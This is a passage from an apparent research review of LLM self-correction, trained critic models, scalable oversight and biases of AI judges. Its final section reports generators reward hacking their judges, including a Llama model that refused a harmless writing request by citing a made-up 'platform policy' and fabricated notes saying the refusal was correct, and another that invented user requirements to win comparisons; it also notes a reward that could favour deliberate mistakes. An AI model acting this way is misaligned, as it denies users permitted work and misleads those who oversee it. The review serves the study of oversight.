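A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised the share of words used from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to ask clearly for every word, the first draft used 81.8% of them, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%.

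*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature and found no major study in which a prompted model improved its own answers on general tasks without leaked information about the correct answers or a weakened first attempt. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked with one simple question.

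Outside feedback did help models improve their work when the feedback was reliable, but what the improvement shows depends on the study's design. If a model may search the web only while revising, an improvement may just show that searching helps, since the model could have searched before answering. Studies that use test results as feedback are fairer, because a program can only be tested after it is written.

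Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to self-correction is producing reliable criticism, since models can usually use good criticism. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) later complicated this conclusion by finding that three models all became worse at fixing their errors when told where the errors were.

### Why revision can lower accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then revises its answers, correcting 25% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It gains 5 answers (25% of 20) and loses 8 (10% of 80), so it ends with 77. The score falls, even though the correction rate is two and a half times the spoiling rate, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 50 right answers would end with 57.5.

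Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the general rule as

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × repair rate − *A* × spoiling rate,

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate for revision to help. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high. The better a model already is, the more careful it has to be about changing its answers.

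Zhang measured how often 29 models with publicly available parameters corrected their wrong answers and how often they made right answers wrong. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because 89% of its first answers were right. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right.

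That starting score is suspiciously low for grade-school problems. Some of the gain may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read the first time. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that repaired formatting can look like self-correction in small and mid-sized models.

A system could avoid some of the damage by revising only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for another Qwen model on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it's unclear from the records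 whether every classifier was tested on new questions.

If a model repairs 25% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones in every round, its accuracy moves towards 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or 71%, wherever it starts. More rounds therefore lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 80% and raise that of one that starts at 20%. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to very hard problems. If each round repaired a wrong solution 3% of the time and spoiled a right one 1% of the time, a model that almost never solved a problem in one attempt would eventually be right 75% of the time, though only after many rounds. The paper reports that long runs solved problems that single attempts had missed.

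Models may correct a smaller share of their mistakes as they improve, because the errors that remain are harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and repaired 26.8% of its mistakes, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and repaired 16.7%. This is weak evidence, since the DeepSeek model made only about 30 mistakes and repaired about five.

### Training a model to revise

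Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve both rates through training. They first trained a model to imitate examples of successful corrections, but it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, and learning to correct those did not help the trained model correct its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer also failed, because a model can earn that reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

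Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so the model has to raise its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one's reward:

bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it is still wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

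In principle, this bonus could teach a model to make mistakes on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns a total reward of 3, while two correct answers earn 2. There is no sign that this happened, since 60.0% of first answers were correct both with and without the bonus.

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and tested it on 500 other problems. They reported repairs and losses as shares of all problems. The table converts these shares into the rates used above.

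| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Most of the improvement in revision came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between SCoRe's 4.4-point gain from revising and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. But anyone using the untrained model could skip the revision and keep its first-answer accuracy of 52.6%. SCoRe's final score is 11.8 points above that, and 7.4 of those points come from better first answers.

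Revision helped more in programming. When Gemini 1.0 Pro revised its programs, the share that worked rose from 52.4% to 64.6% with SCoRe training and from 53.7% to 56.7% without it. When a SCoRe-trained model was limited to 32 solutions per mathematics problem, taking the most common answer among 32 separate attempts added 7.4 points, while revising each of 16 attempts before the vote added 10.5.

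Training requires labels because the reward depends on an answer key or a set of tests, but the trained model can revise without labels. The experiments covered only one round of revision. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that trains models to verify and correct individual steps. The method outperformed earlier step-level training methods.

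### The same error from someone else

A model may leave an error in place because it can't recognise the error, or because it doesn't look for errors in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, in two places. In one condition the statement was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

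Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the errors. Tsui suspects that their training data rarely showed anyone doing so. The typical example in ordinary training sets for chat models contained no words like "wait" or "hold on", while typical examples in two large sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and their text often includes changes of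 approach.

Tests with planted errors may make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author was not enough for most of these mistakes, perhaps because the model didn't know the right answer.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test that included reasoning models. They placed a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 30 cases, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected wrong arithmetic that appeared only in its reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of the errors when they were repeated as a memory entry. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7%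 of the errors that appeared only in its reasoning, and repeating them elsewhere brought no statistically clear improvement.

Part of the effect comes from repeating the claim, which draws attention to it. In a follow-up on one model, setting the repeated claim apart without attributing it to anyone produced some of the increase. Chen and colleagues also counted only explicit rejections. Models often ignored the wrong claim and silently worked out the right answer, so changing the label made errors more visible but did not improve final answers.

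*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less likely to accept a correct fix to their own draft than a fresh model was. It found little or no difference, although models do tend to favor their own outputs when grading.

### How far the 2023 result still holds

Newer models can improve their reasoning without outside feedback when answers are easy to check, so Huang and colleagues' broad conclusion no longer holds. On other tasks, revision still adds little and sometimes makes answers worse. The most capable model in these studies is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the evidence does not cover the strongest current models.

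*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Haiku corrected 12.75% of all answers but made 13.25% wrong, so its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, too small a change to rule out chance.

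Some of the gains from self-revision don't look like successful checking. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had few right answers to begin with.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same computing time for separate attempts. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse as it revised its answers, but its results kept improving with more separate attempts when the most common answer was chosen. The paper attributes the decline to errors in earlier drafts, which make later attempts more likely to repeat the same mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B was among the worst affected models, so the decline may be smaller in others.

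Reasoning models already revise as they write, which may leave less for a separate round of revision to fix. However, *First Try Matters* (2025) tested eight such models and found that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

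*RefineBench* (2025) scored answers against checklists and let models revise them over several rounds. Without feedback, average scores changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. All but the smaller models improved much more when told what to fix.

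## Critic models that report errors to a human or another model

A program can act on a verifier's score automatically, but a critic's report has no effect until a human or another model decides whether to believe it. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the reader may be able to run the program to check. If that isn't possible, the reader has to judge the claim by how convincing it sounds, and may reject a correct program. When a critic reports no flaws, the reader must either trust it or check the whole answer.

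Models that act on their own criticism often change correct answers to wrong ones, as the previous section described. A human or another model can discard false claims before the answer is revised, so a critic may be useful even if many of its claims are wrong.

### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used examples from people to train language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary had to describe the setting of a story about a king called Steve. It placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

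In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

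Some of those extra flaws might not have been real. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Readers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. The writers also judged whether each criticism of their summary was valid, and about the same share was valid with help (71%) as without (73%). With help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

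The task was not very hard for people, taking them about ten minutes at most. The experiment shows that a critic can make people more thorough, but not that it can help them judge work beyond their ability.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how much a model detects but leaves out of its critiques, so they measured three abilities on one scale:

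- **Generating.** The model writes one answer, and the score is its average quality.
- **Recognising.** The model writes two answers and picks the one it rates as less likely to contain a flaw. The score is the quality of its pick.
- **Stating.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and picks the answer with the less serious flaw. The score is again the quality of the pick.

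If a model scores higher at recognising errors than at stating them, its ratings contain information that its critiques lack. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and for a logic puzzle. On six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions, where a program replaced the human judge, models scored higher at stating errors. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but the gap between recognising and stating errors stayed about the same.

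One explanation for the gap is that the models detect errors they don't explain. But a model could also rate a summary by its style, for example by recognizing the habits of a writer whose summaries often had flaws, without detecting any particular flaw. The score for stating errors is also biased, because the judge discards the model's wrong guesses. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

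### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", and it checked only that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check with a similarly named folder. For instance, a path that begins "/safedir-old" would pass.

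Critics trained only on ordinary ChatGPT code did badly, probably because raters who didn't know where the bugs were often disagreed about which critique was best. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors tried to write bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

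For the tests, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced by itself. The 63% is the better guide to ordinary use because the inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, though a person had already caught all the natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors lost mainly because they made fewer comments, and expect that some people could beat the models.

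Making more comments has a cost. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT did, but still far more than people. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest

score = reward model's rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

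Suppose one critique has a rating of 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a rating of 0.4 and criticises five. Each critique's score is its rating plus λ times the number of passages it criticises. If λ is 0.1, the first critique scores higher (1.2 to 0.9), but if λ is 0.3, the second does (1.9 to 1.6). The researchers could adjust this trade-off but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because they would have had to train a separate model for each setting to find out.

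The CriticGPT study also tested teams, in which contractors started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. On natural bugs, the teams were more thorough than contractors alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. The teams reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT but more than unaided contractors. They were also more thorough than CriticGPT at any setting with the same rate of false problems. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering the model's critiques.

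CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% that poorly. Part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed false claims in the critiques.

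### Training critics on results

CriticGPT's reward came from predicted human ratings, so training could favor critiques that merely look good to raters. When a task has an answer key or tests, researchers can reward a critic based on the results of its advice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for programming with a method called CTRL, described in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. A generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. Training changes only the critic, which receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

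The generator alone solved 7.9% of a set of competition problems. One round of criticism raised this to 8.4% with an untrained critic and 11.8% with the trained one. The trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a much stronger generator, from 20.6% to 23.0%. On a different set of problems, all recent programming ones, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding a critic according to whether the revised answer is correct is too indirect. A critic has to judge whether an answer is right and give advice that helps to fix it, and this reward can miss mistakes in the judgement. If a problem is too hard for the generator whatever advice it gets, a critic that correctly reports an error receives 0, the same as one that approves the wrong answer. If the generator ignores a false criticism and keeps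 a right answer, the critic still receives 1.

In experiments on mathematics, critics that received this reward became too cautious, preserving right answers but correcting few wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one. This made the critics too aggressive, and they turned more right answers into wrong ones. Under either reward, critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

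Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages:

1. The critic receives 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The revised answer plays no part.
2. The critic receives 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict on the original was right. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from the critic that stage 1 produced.

In the hard-problem example, stage 2 gives the critic 0.2 for correctly reporting the error and nothing for approving the answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic. The first three columns of figures give the share of final answers that were right.

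| Critic | Competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics | Multiple-choice algebra | Correct verdicts, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Trained on example critiques only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.0 points is the average improvement over having no critic. The average improvement over CTRL is 3.9 points. A round of criticism and revision takes about three times as much computation as a single answer, so Xi and colleagues compared a vote among revised answers with a vote among three times as many unrevised ones. The vote among revised answers did better on competition mathematics.

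Rewarding the critic directly for correct verdicts seems to help in both stages. With a smaller model on competition mathematics, every version that included this reward judged at least 77.7% of answers correctly, against 69.3% for CTRL. On multiple-choice algebra, a version with neither the verdict reward nor the penalty in stage 2 judged 61.6% correctly, slightly below CTRL's 62.2%. Leaving out stage 1 lowered final accuracy by 1.0 point on competition mathematics and 2.8 points on algebra. The critic's wrong verdicts still lower scores after training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on competition mathematics rose from 58.4% to 63.1% when an answer key replaced the critic's verdicts.

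On tasks without an answer key or tests, the reward would have to come from a reader, such as the AI judge that Elasky and colleagues showed single critiques to. A critic could then be rewarded for being persuasive instead of correct.

### Readers who already trust the model

People may not use help in checking an answer because they already believe the answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this with 106 freelancers, who answered two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These questions are a weaker form of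 help than a critique because they point to topics rather than errors.

Participants with the research questions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many took their failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

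An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing criticism. People who discussed each question with a model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. A second group, which also read arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues report that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

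A person and a model can also do better together than either does alone without checking each other's work. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing, and wrong answers were more common after longer conversations. They suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the rest would score 82.5%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

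Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. The DeepFact specialists described in the background section benefited from AI help, but they were working in their own fields.

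### Criticising the critique

If a critique is hard to judge, another critic could criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one below. For example, a long proof is hard to check, but a critique of it has already picked out the key steps. This won't hold for every task. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan for climate change may raise hard economic questions, whose answers may depend on climate forecasts.

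In these experiments, a critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, writes an assessment and gives its own answer. A critic at the next level reads the two answers and two critiques of them, then gives its own answer. Thirty-two graduates first did this with one another's work. On school mathematics, 66.3% of first answers were right, compared with 82.5% of critics' answers, 90.6% of answers from critics of critiques and 93.8% at the level above. On four of the five tasks, people also spent less time per question when critiquing critiques than when giving a first answer.

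Some of this gain comes from pooling more people's work. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a vote among critiques that took about the same total effort. The critique of critiques led by 4.0 points in mathematics. On the other four tasks it led by 0 to 2.6 points, or fewer than two of the 64 questions.

The same people then judged the work of AI models on harder questions, where the models outperformed them. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

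| Questions and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person with two AI answers | Person with answers and AI critiques | Person with a further level of AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

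People who saw two AI answers did better than either the person or the model alone in all four comparisons. Most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques raised the number of correct answers by one, two and five in three comparisons and lowered it by two in the fourth. Adding a further level lowered accuracy in three of the four. The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Readers most need a critic when a model always makes the same mistake, because its two answers agree and give no warning.

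These studies don't establish that critiques are easier to judge than answers. Wen and colleagues had people answer the original question at every level, with more material each time, but did not score whether they judged the critiques correctly. Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, the same as when comparing summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug, which someone checking new code wouldn't have.

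Wen and colleagues tested AI judges more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of items in which one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. The model gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when the items were answers, 55.7% when they were critiques and 52.3% when they were critiques of critiques, so moving up a level didn't make the choice easier. The smaller Gemma 2 9B improved from 42.3% to 46.5% and then 51.1%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

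## AI judges: their biases and the errors they share with the models they grade

Developers rely on AI judges most for work without an answer key, such as essays and advice. One judge may grade every answer in a training run, so if it gives longer answers higher scores, training will push the model toward longer answers.

### From a verdict to a reward

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe pairwise comparison as the most common set-up. The judge is given a question and two answers, and may write out its reasoning before naming the better answer. In other set-ups, the judge reads one answer and either gives it a number or gives a verdict on each item in a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as whether a medical reply tells the user when to see a doctor.

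In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used AI comparisons to train a model, in a method called Constitutional AI. An AI model read pairs of answers and used written principles to choose the less harmful answer in each pair. The researchers trained a second model to predict such choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness, but the AI replaced them in judging harm.

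A judge can also supply the reward directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges score each answer from 0 to 9. Whole numbers don't separate similar answers well, so the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability *p*(*x*) that the judge gave it:

reward = Σ *x* × *p*(*x*).

If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. The training algorithm then compares the rewards of eight answers to the same prompt. In a pairwise version, an answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers it beat. Eight answers need only eight scores but form 28 pairs, and pairwise training took about six times as long. Kenton and colleagues use a judge's grades without a debate as the baseline for their debate training.

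### Position, length and tone

Zheng and colleagues described three biases of AI judges in 2023. The judges favored answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. Researchers measure the effect of position or length by changing only that feature and counting how many verdicts change.

Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

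excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on repetition.

Lukassen and colleagues tested two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. If swapping two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the same prompt changes 4%, the excess from swapping is 8 percentage points.

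Position bias has almost disappeared from the newer judges. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points for the two older judges and at most 6 for those from 2026. Small models still have the problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a swap changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 12% to 15% from stronger MiniMax models. Users can cancel the bias by asking in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the cost.

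Lukassen and colleagues tested for length bias using pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and added padding to one answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias would pick the better answer and look unbiased. The researchers therefore also padded the better answer, and found a bias in every 2026 judge. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, since padding can make a clear answer less clear.

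The newer judges were also unaffected by claims that most people preferred one of the answers. But rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or adding an invented citation, affected them as much as it affected the older judges. Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 8.6 to 11.3 points for the 2026 judges and 8.7 for GPT-4o. The newer judges have different biases from GPT-4o but don't seem less biased overall.

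Many developers train a smaller model as a judge because it costs less to run than a large one and is less prone to common biases. Singh and colleagues found that these judges go out of date. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge couldn't do well by recognizing which model was better. On competition mathematics, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the drop came from outdated training data.

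### Preference for similar models

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favor their own outputs. This preference is harder to isolate than position bias, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best answers. Researchers need an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key, to tell bias from accurate grading.

Shared errors can produce this preference even if the judge doesn't favor its own style. A judge that works out its own answer and looks for a match will pass a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. In one collection of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random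 choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially models from the same company, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

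Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers. Nine judges graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct ones. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. They measured similarity as

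similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance, mostly because both are right. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities the models assign to each option as well as their final choices.

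Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After accounting for the accuracy of the graded models, the researchers found that the correlation fell but remained positive, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. The researchers did not change a model's similarity while keeping its ability fixed, so the experiment can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

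All nine judges date from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges, but not for self-preference. The problem may have grown since 2024. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data.

### What generators learn from a judge

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately, to see what generators learn from a judge's errors.

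Their tasks were open-ended requests without correct answers, so they chose a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. Its scores served as the labels for training smaller judges from the Qwen3 family:

- The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the reference judge's score directly.
- The reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to its scores.

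Each small judge supplied the reward for training three generators: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reference judge then scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Most generators trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. They eventually received the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores for the same answers fell. Using a larger judge delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. Penalizing the generator for drifting far from its original behavior did not prevent it either.

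With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these gains were not real improvements. One request asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused and wrote that "platform policy" forbade the task. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and a made-up policy banning this exact request. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

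The table shows how closely some of the small judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also shows what happened when these small judges supplied the reward.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end of training |
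| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low by the end of training |
| 4B, reasoning learned only through reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Low by the end of training |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

The two 4B judges had almost the same agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set, but only the one that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning produced generators that the reference judge scored highly. It probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a trick that fooled one also fooled the other. The high scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges made the generators more useful.

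Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard, a public test that compares a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. In the creative-writing part, the Llama model won about 90% of comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on difficult general requests, but a version trained with a pairwise judge reached 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. That version's answers included requirements the user had never set, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real. The other two generators did not do as well on this test, so not every model finds such an effective trick.

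### Judges that are wrong about the same answers

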